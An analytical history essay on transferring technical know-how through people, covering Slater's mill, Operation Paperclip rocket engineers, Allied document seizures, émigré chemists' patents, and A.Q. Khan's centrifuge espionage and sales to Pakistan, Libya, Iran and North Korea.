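Some of the delay came from war and weak demand rather than ignorance. In the Philadelphia region in 1820, jennies still had 48 percent of the spindles whose type Jeremy could identify, and mules had 14 percent. British cotton spinners had largely switched to the mule by then. But the Philadelphia figures include wool, which the water frame could not spin into ordinary woollen yarn, and they cover only about a fifth of the region's spindles. A mule also cost more and needed a skilled operator, so some owners may have chosen the jenny deliberately.

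Weaving was mechanized later than spinning. In 1809 Slater's partners were still using hand looms. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, obtained the design of the power loom in Britain in 1810–11. Jeremy counts this among the most effective industrial espionage in early British textile mills. Lowell was not a mechanic, so he hired Paul Moody, an experienced Massachusetts machinist, and they had a loom working at Waltham by 1814.

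Observation was enough for Lowell, unlike the two Scots in the 1780s, because he could hire a machinist like Moody. Jeremy argues that once a country had adopted a new system, it could learn about improvements from drawings, models or machines alone. British experts still disagreed in 1824 about whether drawings were enough. Leading London engineers told Parliament that the French could copy textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk thought a copyist needed a full-sized machine, not just drawings or a model. The manufacturers were probably the better judges, since the London engineers had built very little textile machinery, though the manufacturers also had more to fear from French competition.

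### Dates for estimating the time saved

Several dates could mark the beginning or end of the Pawtucket project:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Moses Brown leases the shed | April 1789 |
| Slater arrives | 18 January 1790 |
| Water-powered machines working, by the Historical Society's account | About March 1790 |
| First yarn from the complete system | 20 December 1790 |
| First sale of entirely machine-spun yarn | June 1791 |
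| Purpose-built mill opens | July 1793 |

The project actually took 20 months with its recruit (T1), measured from the lease to the first yarn from the complete system. Slater was there for the last 11 months.

T0, the time it would have taken without him, is much harder to estimate. Brown's firm had failed for nine months before Slater came, which shows only that it needed longer than that. T0 may have been shorter for the United States as a whole. Pollard applied for his patent on 29 June 1790, while Slater was still building, so another American was already working on the same machine. If Pollard or some later immigrant would have succeeded within two or three years, Slater saved the country less time than the legend implies. Later mills nearby, such as the spinning company other investors founded at Warwick, Rhode Island, in 1794, are a poor guide to T0 because their founders could have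 learned from Pawtucket.

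## Moving a whole team: German rocket engineers in the United States

Samuel Slater came to Rhode Island alone and had to find woodworkers and metalworkers there, but in 1945 the United States Army took an existing team. About 120 of the engineers behind Germany's V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, moved to Texas with their leader, Wernher von Braun. The Army also shipped enough parts to build about 100 missiles. Less than 24 years later, a rocket developed under von Braun's direction sent astronauts to land on the Moon. Americans were also building large rockets without the Germans, though popular histories often credit the Germans with the Moon landing.

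### Operation Paperclip

The heads of the American armed forces set up Project Overcast in July 1945 to bring German specialists to the United States. They renamed it Paperclip in March 1946, after the paperclips on the files of the most valued candidates, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip* (2007). *Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann, 2023) describes two aims, "exploitation", which meant catching up in fields where Germany was ahead, and "denial", which meant keeping experts away from the Soviet Union. Denial became the main aim as the Cold War set in.

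The programme's size is a poor guide to how much know-how moved, because recruiting experts also kept them from Moscow, even if they did nothing useful in America. Editha Karl-Kroupa, a chemist who specialised in radioactive elements, waited more than six months in 1953 while officials offered her services to over 20 large companies. She eventually became an analytical chemist at Monsanto.

The usual figure for Paperclip is about 1,600 specialists, but it probably includes later programmes. Hagmann gives 642 arrivals under Paperclip and related programmes by the end of 1952, and cites the historian Michael Neufeld's estimate of about 900 in total from Germany and Austria. The National Archives hold about 1,700 case files, but some of the people in them never left Europe.

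Army officers chose recruits by questioning captured specialists and working through lists. One list came from Werner Osenberg, a German scientist who had catalogued researchers for the Nazi government. According to Coffee or Die, the list reached Major Robert Staver, an American intelligence officer, after someone recovered it from a toilet in Bonn.

Membership in the Nazi Party did not disqualify anyone. *What Was Operation Paperclip?* gives the familiar account that President Truman barred active Nazis and that officials evaded the ban by removing incriminating details from the files. The historian John Gimbel rejected the idea that officers had brought such people in against presidential orders. National Geographic notes that von Braun had been an SS officer. Prisoners from the Dora concentration camp built the V-2 in tunnels near Nordhausen. About 60,000 people passed through Dora and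 its subcamps, and roughly a third of them died. Arthur Rudolph, who managed production in the tunnels, later managed the Saturn V programme. He left the United States in 1984 to avoid a hearing about his past.

### From Fort Bliss to the Moon

Von Braun and a few colleagues landed in Delaware on 20 September 1945, and the Army soon sent them to Fort Bliss, Texas. Their first job was to prepare captured V-2s for launch at White Sands, New Mexico. The first flew on 16 April 1946 and 63 more followed, mostly carrying scientific instruments.

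For almost five years the team built very little that was new. The Army had little money for missiles, and the United States already had bombers that could carry atomic bombs. The Germans worked on a small project for a faster missile, which never entered service, and they could not leave the base without an escort. They still had all their know-how, but the Army had no large project to use it on.

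In April 1950 the Army moved the German engineers to Huntsville, Alabama. The Korean War began two months later and military budgets rose. The Redstone, a longer and heavier successor to the V-2, first flew in August 1953, almost eight years after von Braun's arrival. A modified Redstone launched Explorer 1, America's first satellite, on 31 January 1958. In 1960 the team moved to NASA, the new civilian space agency, where von Braun became the first director of the Marshall Space Flight Center. Another Redstone carried Alan Shepard, the first American in space, in May 1961. The Saturn V first flew in November 1967 and launched the first Moon landing mission in July 1969.

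### What the team brought

The V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, and its pumps had to push more than 100 kilograms of these liquids into the engine every second. Gyroscopes sensed any turn, and vanes in the exhaust corrected it. The economic historian Mark Harrison puts the thrust at 25 tons and describes the missile as in a class of its own (*New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*, 2000). The Germans had launched thousands of V-2s, and many had blown up or gone astray, so the team knew about faults that no drawing of the finished missile would show.

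They also knew how to work together. A captioned photograph in *Twelve Scientific Specialists of the Peenemuende Team* (Ullo, 2016) shows twelve men from Peenemünde, the German rocket centre, who led the Army's space work at Huntsville. Ernst Stuhlinger, for example, ran research projects, and Helmut Hoelzer ran computing. The studies of bankrupt employers found that inventors lose output for years when their teams break up, and this group largely avoided that loss. About 90 percent of Paperclip recruits stayed in America permanently, according to Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun's "Rocket Team" and America's Military-Industrial Complex*, which gave colleagues plenty of time to learn from them.

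Besides the engineers, the Army had the missile parts from Nordhausen and about 14 tons of documents that the Germans had hidden in a mine. The American record therefore shows the combined effect of people, hardware and papers, as in the Chinese steel plants that received both Soviet machines and Soviet experts.

### What Americans supplied

The Redstone's engine combined German and American work. It was developed from the V-2 engine, whose combustion chamber had 18 separate cups at the top, each spraying in fuel and oxygen through its own pipes. The Germans had tried to replace the cups with a single flat plate full of holes, which would be simpler to make, but the flame burned unevenly. Engineers at North American Aviation, a Californian aircraft company, studied and copied the V-2 engine, consulted some of the Germans, and got a flat plate to work. Their engine produced 75,000 pounds of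 thrust, compared with the V-2's 56,000, and weighed much less.

Other American rocket work depended much less on the German team. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which grew out of a student rocket group at the California Institute of Technology, launched its WAC Corporal rocket in the autumn of 1945, before any V-2 had flown in the United States. For Explorer 1, von Braun's team supplied the rocket's first stage, and the laboratory built the satellite and the three upper stages, a cluster of 15 small solid-fuel motors.

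The aircraft company Convair developed Atlas, America's first intercontinental missile. Its chief designer, the Belgian-born engineer Karel Bossart, saved weight by making the fuel tanks so thin that they needed internal pressure to keep their shape. Bossart's group had flown a small test rocket with swivelling engines in 1948. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that Atlas did not use V-2 technology as such, although the American V-2 flights gave its builders confidence. That is true of the airframe, but the engines came from North American's engine group, which had started with the V-2.

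The Saturn V depended on far more people than the Germans could have supervised directly. Boeing built the first stage, North American the second and Douglas the third, and IBM built the ring of guidance equipment on top. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak. Some good decisions also came from outside Huntsville. The Germans had always preferred to test a large rocket one stage at a time. In 1963 George Mueller, an American engineer who had just taken charge of NASA's human spaceflight, ordered them to fly all three stages together on the first test. They objected at first, but the test succeeded, and the slower method would probably have pushed the Moon landing past the end of the decade.

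### How much sooner

The Navy's rival satellite project, Vanguard, provides an unusually good stand-in for T0, the time the United States would have needed to orbit its first satellite without the team. Vanguard put a satellite in orbit on 17 March 1958, 45 days after Explorer 1. By that comparison, von Braun's team saved the country about a month and a half.

The team could have saved much more time. In September 1956 it launched a rocket similar to the one that later carried Explorer 1, but with a dummy top stage, because the government had given the satellite job to the Navy's Vanguard project. With a working top stage, that rocket might have reached orbit 18 months before Vanguard did and a year before Sputnik. The know-how was available by then, and the decision not to use it had nothing to do with the Germans' ability.

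Vanguard had some German influence, since its first-stage engine came from General Electric, which had learned from running the Army's V-2 launches. Without any access to German rocketry, the United States might have taken longer. It's hard to say how much longer, because Americans would still have known that the V-2 worked.

The Saturn V is the strongest evidence that the Germans were decisive. Nobody else in America had kept one group together through two decades of designing, testing and launching large rockets, and no rival project provides a baseline for comparison. The Moon landing would probably have come later without them. But it is much harder to argue that America could not have reached the Moon at all, because Convair, North American and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory were all capable of difficult rocket work.

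### The Soviet Union's Germans

The Soviet Union got few of the team's leaders, yet it moved faster than the United States. Its troops occupied Nordhausen after the Americans had left with the best parts. The most senior rocket engineer it recruited was Helmut Gröttrup, one of von Braun's close associates. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* describes how Gröttrup oversaw hundreds of Germans who redrew the plans for the V-2 and restarted production. By 1946 they were producing flightworthy missiles. Soviet engineers could therefore learn the work in Germany, alongside people who had built the V-2 before and the machines they had used.

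On 13 May 1946 Stalin secretly ordered the whole effort moved to Russia. In October, soldiers put more than 2,200 German specialists in many fields on trains with their families. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* says the occupation commander supplied the troops and railway cars and the interior ministry supplied the guards. Most of the several hundred rocket specialists ended up on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake northwest of Moscow. Soviet officials asked them for designs and calculations but kept them away from the missiles Soviet engineers were building. They sent the Germans home in the early 1950s.

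| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First launch of a V-2 on home soil | April 1946 | October 1947 |
| First home-built missile as large as the V-2 | Redstone, 1953 | R-1, 1948 |
| First satellite | January 1958 | October 1957 |
| First intercontinental missile to fly its full range | Atlas, November 1958 | R-7, August 1957 |

The R-1 was an improved copy of the V-2, so the second row compares a copy with a new design. The Soviet lead in the last two rows is harder to discount. If German experts had been decisive, the United States should have been ahead, since it had von Braun.

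Harrison's account suggests several reasons why it wasn't. Soviet engineers had been flying liquid-fuelled rockets since 1933, and their solid-fuelled artillery rockets were the best in the world, so they knew enough to use what they found in Germany. Harrison also cites the historian Ulrich Albrecht, who found that foreign technology usually needed much new research to suit Soviet conditions, and that plain copying usually failed. The Soviet government also wanted a very powerful rocket because its atomic bombs were bulky. The Americans had less reason to hurry because they were waiting for lighter bombs that smaller rockets could carry.

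Germany's most valuable contribution may have been proof that a large ballistic missile was possible. Harrison points out that Soviet designers had not explored this path before 1945, and that others could repeat what Germany had done. Everyone already had that proof from the V-2 attacks on London.

How much the deported Germans added is still in dispute. War on the Rocks reports that major Soviet memoirs hardly mention them, and that the most-cited one says Soviet engineers had mastered the basics by 1947, but Soviet engineers had obvious reasons to play down foreign help. The publisher of *Gorodomlya Island*, a memoir by the German engineer Werner Albring, links the Germans' work to Sputnik, though it has an interest in making that work seem important. The dates suggest that the Germans saved the Soviet Union considerable time on the R-1 and mattered much less afterwards. The R-2, a longer-range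 missile built by 1949, was based on a different concept, and the R-7 came after the Germans had left.

Egypt had German experts but much less to support them. It hired West German and Austrian rocket engineers around 1960 and launched several rockets in July 1962, but never developed a working guidance system. Israeli agents sent the engineers letter bombs and threatened their families, while West Germany offered them jobs at home. Most had left by the mid-1960s, and the programme soon collapsed. The sabotage makes Egypt an unfair test of what foreign experts can do for a country new to rocketry. Still, Egypt had few engineers who could continue the work alone, while the Germans' departure had little effect on the Soviet programme.

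### Three billion pages

Rockets were a small part of what the Allies wanted from Germany. American investigators visited factories making everything from watches to chemicals, questioned the staff and copied the files. *Science, Technology, and Know-How* (O'Reagan, 2014) compares the American, British and French efforts and finds that the results often disappointed the people who had asked for them. The head of one British processing unit thought perhaps 5 percent of the documents had real value to industry.

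Documents alone were not enough to transfer German technology. In a summary of *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019), O'Reagan says the American programme screened about 3 billion pages, but that using German technology successfully meant working closely with Germans over a long period. He quotes the physicist Robert Oppenheimer: "The best way to send information is to wrap it up in a person." British officials came to a similar view and began arranging longer factory visits for individual firms. France sent students to train in German institutes and brought German experts to its factories.

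Britain also brought in Germans, but only a few. Its chemical industry received 93 and its car industry eight. According to research O'Reagan cites, trade unions and their allies kept German technicians off the shop floor, where skilled manufacturers needed them most.

Some failures had simpler causes. *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II* (Cassidy, 2019), a review of O'Reagan's book, mentions American microfilm that nobody read because it had no index. The Soviet Union shipped entire buildings home but could not put them up because it lacked the blueprints. People and equipment could also be useless without documents.

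In many fields there was also little to learn. American investigators expected marvels but found machine tools much like their own. A US Army surgeon thought the methods in German military hospitals were about 20 years out of date. Companies had a motive to belittle foreign products, but O'Reagan found such remarks in so many journals and from so many firms that self-interest is unlikely to be the main explanation. Where the German process was inferior, recruiting a better expert would not have made it worth copying.

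Occasionally a document was enough to transfer know-how. In May 1945 George Schairer, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist, learned at a captured research centre near Braunschweig that sweeping a wing backwards greatly delays the problems aircraft meet near the speed of sound. He explained the idea in a handwritten letter to a colleague in Seattle and asked him to copy it to rival manufacturers. Boeing redesigned its B-47 bomber with wings swept back by 35 degrees, and North American accepted a six-month delay to do the same to its new fighter. No German had to move to Seattle, because the idea fitted into a few pages and the readers were experts who needed only the suggestion and had wind tunnels to test it.

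### The $10 billion valuation

Histories of these programmes often put the value of the German knowledge taken by the United States and Britain at $10 billion. O'Reagan traces the figure to Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, who made the accusation in a 1947 argument over reparations. Molotov was defending his own country's removal of German factories and had a strong motive to name a large sum. The claim was mostly forgotten until 1990, when Gimbel revived it in *Science, Technology, and Reparations*. Gimbel admitted that any exact figure was speculative but thought $10 billion was "probably not far from the mark". Some later writers have called the figure conservative.

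Nobody has shown what the knowledge was worth to the people who received it. Many estimates from the time added up what German firms had spent on research. The American agency that ran the investigations did something similar in 1947 when it valued its work in the billions. But if an American firm filed the report on a German process unread, it gained nothing and the German firm lost nothing, even if the process had cost a million marks to develop. The $10 billion figure also concerns patents and industrial knowledge in general, so it does not measure what Paperclip's recruits contributed.

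Synthetic fuel shows that the cost of research can differ greatly from its value. Germany had little oil and had spent heavily on turning coal into petrol. The US Bureau of Mines brought over seven German fuel scientists and built demonstration plants at Louisiana, Missouri. The plants made usable fuel, but ordinary petrol was cheaper, and Congress ended the funding in 1953. The plants would have closed even if the scientists' know-how had been perfect. When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, researchers at Texas A&M University returned to the captured German documents, and chemical companies helped pay to translate them.

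### Refugee chemists and American patents

Paperclip's effect is hard to measure because it has no comparison group and much of its work was secret. The best measurement of what German scientists brought to America comes from an earlier group, the Jewish chemists whom the Nazis drove out of universities after 1933. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) found that 93 of the 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria lost their posts, and that 26 of these came to work in the United States.

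They sorted American patents from 1920 to 1970 into technical fields. In 60 fields at least one of the émigrés held a patent, and in another 106 only other German chemists did. They then counted patents by American inventors, leaving out the émigrés' own:

| Patents per field per year | Before 1933 | From 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields with émigrés | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| Fields with other German chemists only | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |
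| Difference | | | +107.8 |

With controls for the age of each field, foreign patenting, and agreements between firms to share patents, the difference fell to 75.4 patents a year, or 31 percent of the average in the comparison fields.

The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have been planning careers in America. This method gives a larger increase, 71 percent. One possible reason is that the émigrés often ended up in weaker fields because antisemitic employers shut them out of better ones. DuPont, for instance, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, for looking too Jewish.

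The growth came mainly from Americans new to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166. Inventors already working in them did not become more productive. The effect built slowly and peaked in the 1950s and early 1960s. Americans who had invented something with an émigré became especially active after 1940, and so did people who had worked with those Americans, which looks like learning-by-hiring on a national scale.

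It is hard to believe that 26 people caused the whole effect. An extra 75.4 patents a year in each of 60 fields comes to about 4,500 a year, or more than 170 for each émigré. Some patents are counted in several fields, but that can hardly explain such a large number. Moser and colleagues point out that many younger refugee chemists who were not yet professors worked in the same fields, so the estimate probably reflects the work of a much larger group. Some of the fields may also have been growing faster already. When the researchers accounted for each field's earlier trend, many of the estimates for single years were no longer statistically significant, though the estimates were still jointly significant.

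The same method would not work for von Braun's team, because rocket engineers in the 1950s worked on classified projects and patented much less than chemists, who patent most of what they invent. The refugees could also teach students and publish their results, so their know-how probably reached more people than that of engineers at an Army base. One Paperclip recruit, the Czech physicist Kurt Lehovec, did leave military work, moving from an Army laboratory to the Sprague Electric Company in 1952. Seven years later he patented a way to isolate the components on a single piece of semiconductor, which became a key step towards the integrated circuit.

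## Centrifuge know-how: success in Pakistan, failure in Libya

The Soviet Union also put captured German and Austrian scientists to work in its nuclear programme. One of them, the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe, worked on gas centrifuges and later took Soviet know-how to the United States. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium, which means it raises the proportion of the rare atoms that split easily. Uranium can fuel a power station when slightly enriched and a bomb when highly enriched.

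Zippe had spent the war as a flight instructor and researcher for the German air force, and by his own account had no idea how to build a centrifuge. Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb* describes how he joined a Soviet group of about 60 experts under the physicist Max Steenbeck and became its lead experimenter. American scientists had given up on centrifuges during the war, partly because their trial models kept breaking down. Zippe's group got its machines to work after years of tinkering.

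The Soviet authorities freed Zippe in 1956 but let him take no notes. At a meeting in Amsterdam the next year, he was astonished at how far behind the West was. "I had it in my head," he recalled. He went to the University of Virginia, reproduced the Soviet machine there under government supervision, and returned to Europe in 1960.

The claim that Zippe did this from memory rests mostly on his own recollection more than forty years later. But the American government clearly thought he had brought something valuable. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes a February 1960 report by Union Carbide, which ran a government nuclear laboratory. The report took Zippe's research into account and concluded that a small secret enrichment plant would not be very difficult to build. By 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed to keep their centrifuge research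 secret.

Zippe had reproduced a centrifuge, which is much less than an enrichment plant. Union Carbide knew of nobody who had successfully run even two centrifuges connected together. Zippe and his colleagues in European industry spent part of the 1960s improving the design. He also wrote down some of what he remembered, and Carrigan notes that one of his reports later helped Iraqi scientists.

### What Khan took from the Netherlands

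Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with degrees from Dutch and Belgian universities, joined a Dutch engineering laboratory called FDO in May 1972. FDO worked for Urenco, a consortium that enriched uranium for Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands with Zippe-type centrifuges. Laufer (2005) reports in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* that Khan visited Urenco's Dutch plant at Almelo within a week of starting. His employers allowed the visit even though he had no clearance for it.

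It is unclear whether Khan intended to spy from the start. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, finds no sign that he was collecting information for Pakistan before 1974. India tested a nuclear device that May, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. But according to Laufer, Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he joined FDO because he kept asking about technical matters outside his work.

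Late in 1974, Khan spent 16 unsupervised days translating documents about Urenco's more advanced German machines. He also took documents home, where his wife helped translate them. He asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him, and someone noticed him carrying a writing pad in the production area. His employer moved him off centrifuge work in October 1975. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials.

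Khan had much less practical experience with centrifuges than Zippe, who had spent years making them work. His job at FDO concerned only one aspect of the machines, so he depended heavily on documents. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* describes Khan's plans as incomplete and inaccurate, and says Urenco had already abandoned the design. The plans also did not explain the reasons for the designers' choices. After Khan returned to Pakistan, he and his intermediaries kept contacting people at Urenco and its contractors for more information, which suggests he knew he was missing something.

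### What suppliers and Pakistani engineers added

Pakistan started buying parts from Urenco's suppliers in August 1975, before Khan had left the Netherlands. His list of companies may have been as useful as the blueprints. The suppliers had already learned to make parts to Urenco's standards, so Pakistan could buy the parts without first learning how to make them. Khan could even visit one supplier's factory, because the Dutch authorities did not grasp how serious his actions were until 1979. Burr concludes that espionage would not have been enough without the equipment Pakistan bought through secret purchasing networks.

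Khan joined Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission in 1976 but soon quarrelled with its managers. That July, Bhutto gave him control of uranium enrichment and a laboratory of his own. The laboratory's engineers had to turn faulty plans and foreign parts into working centrifuges. They first enriched uranium less than 28 months after Khan left the Netherlands, on 4 April 1978 according to Laufer or 6 April according to Khan.

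*A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) reports a television interview in which Khan said that the laboratory reached weapon-grade enrichment by early 1983. He also said that he told Pakistan's president in December 1984 that a weapon was ready. Khan liked to boast, but Laufer also puts the first bomb's worth of uranium in the mid-1980s.

Others besides Khan contributed to the bomb itself. The Atomic Energy Commission, by then his rival, developed Pakistan's first generation of weapons. Pakistan also reportedly received a bomb blueprint from China in the early 1980s, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks this gift hardly sped up the work, because the Pakistanis still had to learn for themselves how to build what the blueprint showed.

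Pakistan fits the pattern Carrigan found, in which countries relied on their own foreign-trained scientists. South Africa followed it more openly. The heads of five of its laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and one later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. Urenco, unlike Argonne, did not intend to teach Khan. But like the South African trainees, he returned to a country he already knew, with a government that wanted what he had learned.

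### How much time Khan saved

If Khan's date is right, Pakistan took about seven years after his return to produce weapon-grade uranium. Union Carbide's 1960 report offers one possible stand-in for T0, the time Pakistan would have needed without him. It estimated that a country with little industry, such as Egypt or Cuba at the time, would need eight years to produce uranium for a weapon, and that an intermediate country, such as Israel or Brazil, would need 6.5 years.

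Montgomery cites a comparison by Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and former adviser to the US State Department. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed a simpler machine themselves took two years on average. The six years probably run to a finished design rather than to the first success in 1978.

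| Stand-in for Pakistan without Khan | Time without him (years) | Actual time (years) | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with little industry, to weapon material | 8 | 7 | 13% |
| Intermediate country, to weapon material | 6.5 | 7 | −8% |
| Average home-grown programme, to a finished design | 2 | 6 | −200% |

A negative share means Pakistan would have been faster without Khan. None of these comparisons is very reliable. Union Carbide assumed that a country with little industry would have help from an advanced one, so its eight-year estimate does not really apply to Pakistan working alone. Kemp's average may include countries with much more industry than Pakistan, and it presumably leaves out programmes that never produced a working machine.

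The best way to judge how much time Khan saved Pakistan would be to compare his design with the simpler machine its engineers had intended to build, but nobody knows how long that machine would have taken. Montgomery says that switching to Khan's design forced the engineers to change all their enrichment plans and caused delays. Khan clearly brought a great deal of information, but it is much less clear that he saved Pakistan much time.

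### What Libya bought

Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya began seeking nuclear weapons soon after he took power in 1969. It had few scientists of its own, so it looked abroad. *Libya Nuclear Overview*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports that Libya tried to buy finished weapons from China in 1970.

In the 1980s Libya hired a foreign expert, reportedly a former employee of a German firm, who started a centrifuge project at the Tajoura nuclear research centre. When the expert's work ended in 1992, Libya still could not produce an operating machine. It had gained some expertise that would have been useful for the next stage, but the project lost momentum after the expert left. Little is known about how good the expert was, so the failure may not have been entirely Libya's fault. An official at the Kurchatov Institute, a leading nuclear research centre in Moscow,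 said in 1992 that Libya had also tried and failed to recruit two of his colleagues.

Libya decided in July 1995 to revive the programme. By then Khan was selling to other countries through the network of companies and middlemen that had supplied Pakistan. In 1997 he provided Libya with 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. Libya did not successfully test one of the assembled centrifuges until October 2000. It then began installing three groups of machines, but by 2002 it had fully assembled only the smallest, a group of nine.

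Libya had meanwhile ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type, and parts began to arrive in December 2002. In October 2003 American and Italian authorities removed five containers of parts from the *BBC China*, a German ship bound for Tripoli. Libya publicly gave up its nuclear weapons programme on 19 December that year.

The network also sold Libya documents on how to design and build a bomb, which arrived in late 2001 or early 2002. Libya later told international inspectors that it had nobody competent to evaluate them. It would have had to ask the seller for help to use them, which suggests that it would have remained dependent on Khan.

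### Why Libya used so little of it

Lack of training only partly explains Libya's failure. Albright (2023) uses Swiss court records in *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology* to show that a Swiss family working with Khan's network gave Libya extensive technical data and training. Libya therefore received more than the Chinese steel plants that got only machines, yet those plants at least raised their output for a while.

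Some of the goods Libya bought were poor. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that much of the equipment was second-hand and that Khan had to replace some of it. The CIA thought Libya had paid $100 million, but the Libyans said they had understood the price to be $200 million. A customer with more expertise might have rejected the worst items or bargained better.

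Libya also had too few people to do the work. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016), which draws on archives and fieldwork, describes the daily effects. Libyan scientists often did not turn up, and the government could not simply dismiss them because it had so few. It hired many Egyptians, some of whom went on strike during Libya's 1977 conflict with Egypt and apparently won better conditions. Nobody knew how to repair laboratory equipment that broke. Staff left other equipment unopened because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would damage it. Work on centrifuges throughout the 1980s produced "zero results".

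Braut-Hegghammer traces many of these problems to how Gaddafi governed. He dismantled most of Libya's state institutions in the 1970s to keep power in his own hands, which left him few officials who could plan a complicated project or check its progress. Scientists passed on only selected information, and Gaddafi knew too little nuclear science to notice. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* calls his attempt to create a "stateless state" particularly damaging. Even a recruit with perfect know-how would have needed someone to order materials, assign staff and notice when a test had failed.

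Hart and Kile similarly argue in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that Khan's shortcuts brought Libya little closer to a weapon because Libyan scientists and industry had too little absorptive capacity.

Much of Khan's equipment had barely left its packing crates when Libya gave up the programme, according to RUSI. This is weak evidence that Libya could not use it, because parts that arrived in December 2002 or later could hardly have been running a year afterwards. The slow progress with the machines from 1997 is better evidence. Libya had also left earlier equipment unused. In 1986 it received a small plant for preparing uranium, built in portable sections to its own specifications, and kept it in storage until 1998.

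### The same supplier in Iran and North Korea

Iran is thought to have made a deal with Khan in 1987 and received its first centrifuge parts around 1989. Laufer reports that Iran had received more than 2,000 components and partial assemblies by 1995. Iranian scientists may also have trained in Pakistan. The first deliveries were apparently of low quality, as deliveries to Libya often were.

Iran's progress was slow. In 2007, about twenty years after the deal, Carrigan still described Iran as building its enrichment programme. Iran recognised that its original machine was poorly designed but could not test the first centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. It eventually went much further than copying. By 2023, according to RUSI, it had developed at least ten models over four generations and enriched thousands of kilograms of material.

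North Korea moved faster. It received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, and an American visitor in 2010 saw a plant that appeared to have about 2,000 running. Montgomery points out that the North Koreans chose the better of Khan's designs and quickly began making the parts themselves.

| Recipient | Help from Khan | Later progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Returned in December 1975 | First enrichment in April 1978 |
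| Iran | First parts around 1989 | First test of a machine based on a new design in 2009 |
| Libya | First machines in 1997 | Nine machines assembled as a group by 2002, programme abandoned in December 2003 |
| North Korea | About two dozen machines around 2000 | About 2,000 machines apparently running in 2010 |

According to Montgomery, Khan said that Iran and Libya had trouble because both lacked the facilities, skilled people and know-how for the job. This explanation was convenient for him, since it made his sales look harmless. It is also incomplete, because Iran later succeeded.

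The most obvious difference between Iran and Libya is that Iran could train people. Carrigan describes a good education system that produced capable graduates, many of whom the government sent abroad. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its nuclear reactor sites. Reactor training produces engineers who can run a complicated project and learn from its failures, though it does not teach them to build a centrifuge. Iran also kept its program going for much longer than Libya did, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its people.

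### Whether foreign know-how was the barrier

Dennis argues that Khan could not have sold Libya a working weapons programme because the necessary skill would not have come with the equipment. Unless Pakistan had set up an outpost of its own weapons complex there, Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill it lacked. This explains why assembled machines and detailed drawings helped Libya so little, and why a country would want someone like Zippe.

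*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that foreign expertise has become largely unnecessary. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and ordinary manufacturing has improved so much since then that even developing countries may now be able to build one. Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes his finding that 14 countries succeeded "using only a minimum of technical and human resources".

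In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that a state must know how to run a research and development programme to succeed, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, fell short because of their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. He therefore largely agrees with Braut-Hegghammer about Libya. It is still disputed whether a country with competent engineers also needs someone who has built a centrifuge before.

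The cases of the 14 countries suggest that the crucial knowledge can be acquired without an experienced person to pass it on. These countries may still have needed tacit knowledge and developed it through their own trial and error. Dennis similarly says that the Soviet Union and Britain had to reinvent American know-how to build their first atomic bombs. Zippe's experience was also rarer in 1957 than it would have been thirty years later, when many more engineers could have worked out what he knew. An expert's value may therefore depend on how difficult the technology still is when the expert moves.

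Iraq's experience supports the view that institutions matter. Braut-Hegghammer describes competing agencies that blamed each other for delays, and scientists who joked that they were working on "unclear physics". In 1985 the scientists promised Saddam Hussein a breakthrough by 1990, but by 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline. The programme began to make progress after a reorganisation, and she thinks Iraq would probably have had a weapon by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. But Iraq also started buying equipment from Germany and elsewhere in the late 1980s, so better organisation may not fully explain the progress.

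Montgomery goes further than Kemp and argues that Khan's help slowed his customers down. They took on a complicated design with bad plans, and they came to depend on foreign parts instead of learning to make their own. Buying from a shared supplier also exposed them to spying and sabotage. American and British intelligence had infiltrated the network and tracked the parts on the *BBC China* from the factory, and knowledge of the common design later helped saboteurs attack Iran's plant.

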